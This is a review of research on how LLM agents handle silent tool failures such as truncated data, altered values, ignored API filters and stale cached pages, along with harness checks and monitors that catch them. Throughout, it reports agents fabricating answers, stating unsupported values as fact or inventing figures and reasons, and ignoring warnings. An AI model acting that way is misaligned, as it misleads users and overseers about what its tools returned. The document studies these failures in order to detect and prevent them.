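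Other results suggest slow improvement as models get larger. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer wrong results, though not with every tool. In ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of only 4.9 points in recovery, compared with 17.9 points in ordinary task success. Zhu and colleagues fitted that trend to only six open-weight models.

Models can also trust tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined models' tool-assisted solutions to maths problems. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. These figures cover only wrong solutions, so they can't show how often models were right to do so.

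### Warnings and training

In the 480 extra trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no difference, as the models detected 59.6% of altered values with it and 60.6% without it.

Warnings helped in other studies, but the setups were different. The models that Sun and colleagues tested had only one answer to judge and no other task to distract them. The ToolMaze prompt explained how to recover from failures as well as warning about them. As the table shows, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 49% to 76% even on loud temporary faults, which an agent can notice without a warning. Much of the prompt's benefit for that model may therefore come from the recovery instructions.

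Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. This modestly reduced the use of wrong results, by 5.4 points for search and 9.8 for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools returned correct results. Telling agents to compare results with their existing knowledge worked better for search, but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct.

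Training has worked well for failures that produce an error. *PALADIN* (2025) trains models on examples of agents recovering from errors, with extra weight on the corrective steps. During a task, it compares an error with a collection of more than 55 known failures and applies the remedy for the closest match. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. But the method can't catch an altered value that doesn't produce an error.

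Yang and colleagues trained models directly to resist altered search results. Their best method reduced the use of wrong results by at most 4.7 points, and that model's accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points.

In the code test, a simple classifier could tell altered results from correct ones almost perfectly from three models' activations. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with altered results made the models use fewer altered results, but only one of the three clearly gave more right answers. Another approach is to check results outside the model. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses ToolMaze's silent faults to test a monitor that advises the agent, and the SilentGuard study, covered below, puts checks in the harness.

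## Truncated data and invented answers: the RetryRealistic experiment

At the end of one test, an agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the right answer was $48,750. The tool had returned only half the rows and no error. The agent added those rows correctly but assumed that it had all of them.

The example comes from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, published in November 2026 by Gün Kaynar, Boshen Yan and Carl Kingsford of Carnegie Mellon University. Kaynar and colleagues graded the answer, whereas Kraishan scored the final state of a simulated system.

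### Nine faults among real files

The RetryRealistic test environment gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, small databases and a local web server. If the agent lacks permission to read a file, it gets the operating system's own error message. The environment has 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranges from two to seven. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it that avoids the fault.

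A fault occurs the first time the agent makes a particular call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults are permanent. One of them, which the paper calls "partial success", returns degraded data as if the call had worked. The data may be missing rows, or a reply from the web server may contain numbers on the wrong scale.

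Four agents attempted each task three times under every suitable fault, for 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the truth and classed it as correct, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. When Kaynar and colleagues had two models judge how an agent had gone wrong, the models agreed on only 67% of runs, but they agreed on 94% when choosing among these three outcomes.

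| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

"Honest failure" is a generous label because it includes runs that produced no answer. Haiku was right nearly as often as DeepSeek, but it fabricated answers in about half of its failures, compared with one in six for DeepSeek.

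The next table pools the four agents and sorts the runs by fault.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
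| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication in every agent, and its overall fabrication rate of 38.3% probably understates the problem. Of the 324 runs with this fault, 17 never reached it, and in another 84 it changed nothing, for instance because the original reply had only one row. If none of those 101 runs ended in fabrication, the rate among the other 223 was about 56%.

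Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model, and calculate that it explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication (6.1% versus 3.8%). Both shares are small, so most of the variation must come from other sources, such as the individual task and chance.

The success rate after a permission denial was low partly because the rules stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that ban, DeepSeek's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. On a real computer, somebody may have set the restriction on purpose, and in that case it is better for the agent to honestly report the denial.

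### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose that agents fabricate answers through what they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees it, without retrying or remarking on it, and bases its answer on that data. On this account, fabrication doesn't come from the pressure of several failed retries, as one might expect.

Some of the evidence linking retries to less fabrication is weaker than it looks. In runs with permanent faults, agents that retried a failing call three or more times fabricated 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. But only retries of visibly failed calls were counted. Calls that return partial data never visibly fail, so those runs, which are the most prone to fabrication, automatically fall into the low-retry group. In runs with permission or login errors, the fabrication rate stayed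 between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

For partial and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated the faulty call itself. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would have returned the same bad data, so these figures don't show that retrying would have helped. The low number of repeats suggests that the agents were rarely suspicious, although some may have doubted the data and gone straight to another source.

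A further experiment gives better evidence, because it kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and changed only what the call returned.

| What the call returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| A denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Agents admitted failure about equally often in all three conditions, but the share of the remaining runs that ended in the right answer differed. A denial made it clear that another route was needed, and agents often found one, so they did worse with partial data than with none. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial, while the smaller Llama did so in 37% and 33% of runs, respectively.

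### When the gap is visible

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper divide between failures the tool reports and failures it doesn't. Each question asks for one exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a bank account balance. The tool never returns a usable value, however often the model retries, and the model has no other way to get it.

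In RetryRealistic, an answer counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the reply couldn't support, repeated a corrupted value as if it were real, or gave a false reason for not having a value, such as a made-up policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 14.1% of the 688 cases in the main analysis when given a prompt typical of deployed agents.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
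|---|---|
| Status "error": server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| Status "ok", value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Truncation did the least harm of the unreported faults here, but in RetryRealistic it was part of the most harmful one. This is because the model can detect when a single value like a bank balance is missing, but it can still add up a list of revenues with half its rows missing and get the wrong total.

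That difference also helps explain why two similar instructions had such different effects. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before every answer, and to choose "FAILED" if the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Adding the same lines to the standard prompts of three popular agent frameworks cut the rate by half to four-fifths. They think the instruction works because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering. None of the nine frameworks they examined includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

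The benchmark contains only failures, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show how often the status line would make an agent reject good data.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a short honesty prompt, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. It lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% after permission denials. On partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%. The agent that reported 32,000 could have followed this prompt exactly, because every number it added up came from a tool. The status line would probably fail on the same case, since the rows that arrived look usable.

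### Removing the written reasoning

RetryRealistic's agents normally write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every fault, and on partial data it went from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% with reasoning, 45.5% without). Writing out the reasoning seems to have helped agents report failure, but not find the right answer more often.

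This does not necessarily contradict Kraishan's finding that reasoning variants noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. In two of Kraishan's three pairs, the variants were separately trained models. The third pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, and even without it the model could still write comments between tool calls. Kaynar and colleagues compared each model with and without the reasoning it wrote before each action. They also measured wrong final answers, whereas Kraishan counted the faults that an agent mentioned.

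### A monitor with four checks

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, run by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to catch what the agents missed. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. It also checks the final answer.

An early version simply asked the model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. The final version does most of the work in ordinary code:

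1. **Grounding.** The code picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and checks that.
3. **Recalculation.** If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, the code works it out again from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ. This happens before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
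4. **Drift.** For the cases that remain, a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection needn't cost a correct result.

The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained most, at around 20 points each. Haiku fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. Some of the benefit may come from a stronger model advising the agent, though a version without the drift check still cut fabrication to 13.4%.

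On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor's checks miss errors like the report of 32,000. That answer contains a value, so the second check doesn't flag it. When the code adds up the retrieved rows, it also gets 32,000. The agent has answered the question in the task, so the drift check doesn't flag the answer either. The step-by-step review starts only after an error, and a truncated reply doesn't contain one. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted.

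The grounding and recalculation checks compare the answer only with the data the agent received, and the fault is in that data. In Halpern and Moses's terms, a monitor that reads only the agent's record has the same view as the agent. To detect the fault, the monitor needs some information about the rows that never arrived.

### Checking that the data is complete

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) tested what happens when a tool supplies that information. The cases come from a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. The tool could fetch only 20 documents, and the code that wrote the output counted those instead of all the matches.

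Three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions from that output or from a corrected version that began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". In the main test of such cases, 62% of answers based on the original wording contained claims that the evidence didn't support, compared with none based on the corrected wording. The corrected version also included a statement that the list was not exhaustive, so the total alone may not explain the whole difference. The models also couldn't make further tool calls, whereas a deployed agent could.

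The wording had the same effect on other models that checked the answers. They accepted a false total every time they saw it with the original output and rejected it every time they saw it with the corrected output. In a separate test, Jeffries gave the checkers 46 false answers that agents had actually written. When the checkers saw only the tool output and were asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted 98%. They accepted none once they also had the missing facts. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a stronger model may misread an interface less often but can't supply a fact that the interface leaves out.

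Suppose the revenue file has 12 rows but the agent receives only six, which add up to 32,000. Three kinds of information would reveal that rows are missing.

An agent can detect truncation with a **row count**. It asks how many rows the file has, gets 12, and compares that with the six it received. In RetryRealistic, the agent could have counted a file's lines with a shell command or queried a database for its number of rows. The fault can't truncate the reply to that query, because it is a single row. The count has to be made at the source, before any data is cut. The archive's tool printed a count made after the cut, so it matched the incomplete list.

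Services that return long lists in pages can include a **page marker**, a field showing that more rows exist, but many agent tools don't pass it on. MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, has no field for marking a result as partial. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to examine the code of 418 search tools. Among those from agent toolkits and MCP servers, about two in five of the tools that limit their results gave no sign that there might be more.

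A truncation marker helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues gave agents tasks such as canceling a customer's flight reservation, where two records matched but the search displayed only one. When the result also gave the total as two, 36 earlier agents still went ahead with the task in 54% of runs. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record and never went ahead. When nothing indicated a second record, these models went ahead in at least 93% of runs.

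A vague warning worked less well than the total number of matching reservations. When the result included a note that other reservations might also match, the newest models mostly stopped, but they also stopped when there was only one reservation. With the total, the agent can act when there is one match and ask when there are more.

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from an open-source program that connects coding agents to outside services, and found no case of an agent asking for the second part of a truncated result. The logs cover only this program, and an agent looking for one file often doesn't need the rest of the list, but adding up a list always requires all of it. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, report that even leading models occasionally mistake five search results for the complete set, although the tool's description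 says it returns at most five. An agent can guard against this by following a simple rule from *PORA* (2026) and treating any result of exactly the page size as possibly incomplete, then reading on until a page comes back short or empty.

The source publishes a **checksum** of the whole file, as in Saltzer and colleagues' file copy, and the harness compares it with one computed from the data it received. Like the row count, the published checksum must be computed before the fault occurs, or it will match the damaged data.

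| Check | Six of 12 rows missing | All 12 rows present, but numbers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the answer from the rows received | misses it | misses it |
| Compare the row count with the source's | catches it | misses it |
| Read the page marker | catches it, if the tool sets one | misses it |
| Compare checksums | catches it | catches it |

The second column matters because RetryRealistic's fault could also rescale numbers. A checksum is the most thorough of these checks, but it suits files better than live queries, because nobody has computed a live query's correct result in advance.

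The harness can make all of these comparisons after every call without using a language model. If the data is incomplete, it can withhold the data from the model and return an error instead, as the next case discusses. The experiment with different replies suggests that this would help, since agents found the right answer more often after a plain denial than after half the data.

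## APIs that ignore part of a request: the SilentGuard study

One search of the gene database at NCBI, a US government biology centre, should have returned a count of 1,567. The API instead returned 37,885, with the status code 200 and no warning, because it ignored a misnamed filter in the request. A row count, which exposes truncated data, would not have caught the error, since the reply was complete for the search without that filter.

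The case comes from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, published in November 2026 by Sajib Acharjee Dip, Brian Ouyang and Lala Motlhabi of Virginia Tech and the drug company Genentech. Their system, SilentGuard, makes the harness test each tool result and decide whether the agent may use it.

### How a filter disappears

A filter is a condition in a request, such as "only human samples". Suppose a catalogue calls its species filter "species", and an agent asks for records with "organism=human" and "sex=female". The server finds no "species" parameter, so it doesn't filter by species. It applies "sex", counts the female samples of every species, and returns a 200 status because no step has failed.

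*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lenient handling" for a server ignoring the parts of a request it doesn't recognise, and "strict handling" for a server rejecting them. Lenient handling keeps old programs running after a provider drops a parameter, but it also hides mistakes.

An agent can easily have the wrong name for a parameter. The provider may have renamed it after the documentation was written or after the model's training ended. Some agents also keep their own instructions for using a service. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can make such instructions outdated, including new web addresses, new versions, retired functions and altered data formats. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests models with renamed parameters and outdated examples. The changes are invented, so the results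 can't show how often real interfaces change in these ways.

### Fifteen public APIs

Dip and colleagues sent each of 15 public research APIs an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered one, and two or three with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count. Here are five of them.

| API | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
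|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3.2 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

A biologist might notice that 2.9 million molecules is too many for a narrow search, but nothing about the iNaturalist figure looks odd.

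The other five APIs rejected the wrong names with an error. One of them, ClinicalTrials.gov, still failed silently by returning shorter pages than the caller had asked for, as did five other APIs. Three APIs ignored a filter whose name was right but whose value contained a typo. Altogether, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault. The survey did not measure how often callers make such mistakes.

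### The count identity

Every human sample in a catalogue is either female or not female. The two groups don't overlap, and together they make up all the human samples, so their counts must add up. If N stands for the count that the API returns, then for any two filters A and B:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If 45 of the 120 human samples are female, the two queries that use a second filter should return 45 and 75 samples, which add up to 120. If the API ignores the second filter, each query returns all 120 human samples, and the total is 240. The harness has to run two extra queries for this check, but it doesn't need any correct count in advance.

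SilentGuard tests every filter in a request, because testing only the last one can miss an ignored filter earlier in the request. For example, if a catalogue holds 400 samples, of which 190 are female, and the API ignores the "human" filter, the agent's query for "human and female" returns 190. "Human and not female" returns 210, and "human" alone returns 400. Since 190 + 210 = 400, the check on the "female" filter passes. Testing the "human" filter reveals the failure. "Female and not human" returns 190 and so does "female" alone, but the two parts add up to 380 instead of 190. Testing every filter takes six extra queries for a request with three filters.

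The next table applies the check on the "female" filter to other faults in the same catalogue.

| What the API does | Human and female | Human and not female | Sum | Human | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | passes |
| Ignores "female" | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | fails |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 265 | 255 | 520 | 120 | fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | fails |
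| Counts one too many | 46 | 76 | 122 | 121 | fails |
| Ignores the word "not" | 45 | 45 | 90 | 120 | fails, although 45 is right |
| Counts 8 samples labelled "female?" as female | 53 | 67 | 120 | 120 | passes, although 53 is wrong |

The check misses errors that are the same in every query, such as the 8 samples that the API always puts on the wrong side. Dip and colleagues also built a server that gives consistent false answers, and the check caught 2.8% of its wrong counts. In Halpern and Moses's terms, the harness has the same view whether the catalogue is true or consistently false, so it would need a second source to tell the two apart.

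The identity also assumes that each sample falls into one of the two groups. If 10 human samples have no recorded sex and the API leaves them out of both groups, the counts no longer add up and the harness raises a false alarm. New records arriving between two queries can have the same effect. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small number of queries.

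### Three other checks

The **value-swap check** repeats the query with a different value. If "organism=human" and "organism=mouse" return the same count, the API has probably ignored the filter. The check caught 26 of the 28 ignored names in the survey, and it works on APIs that have no way to express "not".

The **published-parameter check** compares the parameter names in a request with the API's published list and stops the request if any name isn't on it. It doesn't check values, and it can't detect a filter inside a search string, such as "human[orgn]", which NCBI requires callers to write as part of the search term.

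**Learned checks** are rules that the harness infers from clean replies, such as that a price is always positive or that an end date never comes before a start date. Such a pattern may be a coincidence, so SilentGuard estimates the rule's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of clean examples in which it held. It withholds data only if the estimate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 examples. No learned rule in the tests had more than 52, so these rules only produced warnings.

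When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once. If the count identity or another exact check fails again, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent that the count couldn't be verified. From then on, the harness accepts only a count from a query that passed the checks. After rejecting two answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

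For the main experiment, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 questions about how many of 400 invented records meet two or three conditions. The server returned only counts, so agents couldn't inspect the records. In the faulted runs, it applied one of six faults to every call. Seven open models answered the questions.

| What the harness did when the check failed | Wrong answers | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers with no fault |
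|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it, with a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% and 4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had little effect, although the agents noticed it. Their average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 on clean runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Yang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in models that doubted a calculation in their reasoning but still reported the result.

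Permission to abstain made a large difference only when combined with the check. Without the check, a prompt that urged caution and allowed "cannot be determined" left 73.3% of answers wrong. Sun and colleagues' approach, which gives the model a checklist, left 72.3% wrong.

A second experiment used another model, gpt-oss-120b, as a judge. It varied whether the judge saw the results of the harness's extra queries and whether the judge's verdict served as advice to the agent or as a block on the count. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

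| | Judge advises | Judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| With the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking without the queries failed because a wrong count looks like a correct one. With the queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. The judge also flagged 13.9% of clean runs.

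Three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family went from 70.2% wrong on average to 0.5%, but they responded to warnings very differently.

| | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Sol was wrong most often without a check and made the best use of a warning. For a model like Sol, enforcement adds little protection against wrong answers, though withholding did better on fault-free tasks (100% correct, compared with 86.1% for a warning with permission). When the three models had to run the check themselves, they gave wrong answers only 4.5% of the time, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer. Genentech's policy is to keep the logs of these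 runs private, so nobody outside the company can confirm that explanation.

### When a warning does help

Panthi and Abdelfattah's *Outcome Monitors* seems to contradict these results, because its warnings worked. The monitor learns rules from clean runs. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note naming the rule and listing other tools that could do the same step. The agent may ignore the note. On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, four models completed 28.1% with the notes and 10.9% without.

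Most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of tools. Notes without the list performed no better than no notes, and restoring it added 11.4 percentage points. A warning is more useful if the agent can switch to another tool, which ToolMaze often provides. ToolMaze's faults also tend to break visible rules, as a negative price does. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, the rules that Outcome Monitors learns fired on only 3.5% of the faulted runs, and 72.2% of answers were wrong.

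Learned rules can miss faults that nobody considered when choosing what kinds of rule to learn. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this with faults based on *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working personal-assistant agent. The monitor caught about 46% of the faults, which were designed by someone who hadn't seen the kinds of rule it uses. In one breakdown, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

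On ToolMaze, SilentGuard's only checks are learned ones, so it too could only warn. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, agents using SilentGuard completed 36.0% of tasks with silent faults, compared with 30.5% for Outcome Monitors. Sending every call twice did better than either, at 43.7%, because half of the faults disappear on the second call. But this also repeated bookings, payments and messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

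### What abstaining costs

SilentGuard rarely finds the right count. In the main experiment it made agents answer "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of the faulted runs, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. (Some were correct without it because a fault doesn't always change the count.)

Whether the guard is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses λ points, an unguarded agent scores 16.4 − 74.0λ over 100 faulted runs and a guarded one scores 2.4 − 1.7λ. The guarded agent scores higher when λ is above about 0.19, that is, when a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. If a quarter of all calls are faulty, the guarded agent answers 67% of questions and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong, while the unguarded agent answers 90% and gets 24.6% of those wrong.

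The guard needs no extra model calls, but a faulted run takes 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2, and the model processes nearly three times as much text. Stopping at the first failed check would cut the average number of extra queries per faulty result from 5.2 to 2.3.

The harness could try to repair the count by computing it another way. This repair produced the right count 57.3% of the time on the faults Dip and colleagues designed it for. They then wrote six new fault types and ran the harness, without a model, on 216 cases.

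| | Wrong | Correct | Cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 (61.1%) | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 (24.5%) | 41 | 122 |
| Repair | 102 (47.2%) | 79 | 35 |

SilentGuard's 53 errors came from faults that did not violate the identity, such as a search that also matches related words. Repair found more correct counts, but it labelled 49 wrong ones as verified, which is worse for the user than no answer.

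Dip and colleagues also tested real APIs, giving agents documentation for nine public ones with one filter name changed, as if the documentation were out of date. With the checks on, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Here the agents did recover, because the published-parameter check rejected the bad name and, on most of these APIs, listed the valid ones. With that check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong, so the other checks had no measurable benefit. Most of the remaining errors were on the four APIs that put filters inside a search string, where 29% to 57% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6% or less on the other five.

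An outdated value format is harder to detect. When the documentation gave iNaturalist's dates in the wrong order, the API ignored them. The published-parameter check missed this because the parameter name was valid, so every answer was wrong when that check was used alone. The full system reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct. Four of the seven wrong answers passed the value-swap check because the live total had changed slightly between queries.

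### Values the server doesn't know

Li and colleagues looked more closely at request values, using commercial APIs from 27 vendors. One API searches for people by seniority and company size, and uses the codes "vp" for vice presidents and "51,200" for companies with 51 to 200 employees. Four requests to this API all returned HTTP status 200.

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
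| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not sent | 160,884 |

The unknown word returns a count of zero, as if there were no vice presidents. The API ignores the malformed range, since the count is the same as with no range. Li and colleagues automated this comparison with three queries: one without the parameter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. If the altered value gives the same result as no parameter, the server ignored it.

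When an API's published description stated the allowed values or format in machine-readable form, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When the rule was only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. However, Monid, the service Li and colleagues used to reach the vendors, produced 110 of the 111 errors by checking requests before passing them on. This is good evidence that such a check works, but little evidence about the vendors' own checks. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid. They found machine-readable rules for only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions, so this kind of check could not cover most parameters.

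Agents handled these gaps badly. One API described its department field with a single example, "executive", and in 88 of 88 attempts, models chose a value it didn't recognise. After Li and colleagues added the allowed values in machine-readable form, with the rest of the description unchanged, models made no such mistake in 89 attempts. On two other fields, whose allowed values the description listed in prose, models failed in 9 of 178 attempts. Agents received an empty result in 94 full runs and tried another value in 11 of them, without success. Some tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted value was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a figure.

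The count identity doesn't detect this failure. If the API finds no engineers, it also counts everybody as "not an engineer", so the two counts still add up to the total. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the query without the filter. In one run, that returned 42.6 million people, and it is much more likely that the filter value is wrong than that none of them is an engineer.

Incomplete documentation can also lead an agent to request something other than what the user asked for. One vendor's documentation described a car's condition as "used or new", although its API also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got 21 plausible rows for the wrong cars. The API followed the request exactly, so an agent could detect the error only by checking against the user's original question.

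Sometimes the filter or field doesn't exist in the interface. Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Missing data or fields appeared 38 times and problems with searching, filtering or ranking 20 times, while the agent misinterpreted a good result only 5 times. The API for BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned an empty organism field for one model even though the website showed the organism. With ClinicalTrials.gov, a missing filter let unsuitable trials into the results, although that API rejects misnamed filters. No check can test a filter that the agent never sends, but if the API returns full records, the harness can apply the user's condition to each one.

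### Old data and changed versions

An API can also apply every filter correctly to last year's data. The count identity still holds, because old counts add up too.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how old the web pages behind AI search answers are. They used public counters that only go up, such as the number of the latest block on the Ethereum blockchain, which rises by about 300 an hour. An answer that is 3,300 blocks behind is about 11 hours old. They asked search services from four companies for the current values of eight such counters every 45 minutes for about three days.

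| Service | Typical age of the answer |
|---|---|
| Google | nearly current |
| OpenAI | about 1 hour |
| xAI | about 8 hours |
| Anthropic | about 11 hours |

The slower services keep copies of pages and reuse them, even for other customers. A website can use the Cache-Control header to set how long a copy stays valid or to forbid storing it, but these services largely ignored the header. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's service began to respect a ban on storage, at least on the researchers' own test pages. It still answered questions about one public counter from a copy more than ten days old, although that page had the same ban. These services change quickly, so the ages reported for their copies may hold only for autumn 2026.

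Of the four APIs, only Anthropic's reports when it fetched a page. These timestamps showed that 65% of its answers about 90 frequently changing home pages used copies more than an hour old, and 7% used copies more than a week old. An agent should read the fetch time from the tool's timestamp field, not from a model's answer, which can be wrong. When Google's service failed to fetch an earthquake feed, its model gave timestamps that matched the time of the question except for the year, which was two to four years too early.

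An agent can detect stale data without a timestamp by checking a value that it knows should have changed. The counter at crates.io, a software registry, rises about every two minutes, so an agent that reads the same number twice, 45 minutes apart, knows that the second reading is old. OpenAI's service returned one crates.io value over many rounds, and some of those answers were about 40 hours out of date. The same test detects a retired endpoint that keeps answering from a database nobody updates, instead of failing visibly with "not found".

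To get a fresh page, an agent can add a random extra parameter to the address. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI then treated the address as a new page and fetched it. This works because websites usually ignore parameters they don't recognize, which is also why filters can silently fail. But after a test page changed, OpenAI's service downloaded the new version and still gave the old content in about 60% of follow-up answers. Chen and colleagues suspect that it answers from its stored copy and uses the download to update that copy for the next question.

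The services store errors as well. When a page failed once and then recovered, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours. An agent that relies on that service could report a fault that had cleared hours earlier.

How often an agent should fetch data again depends on how quickly the data changes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) gives the examples of stock prices, which may be out of date within seconds, and the list of United Nations members, which an agent might check once a year.

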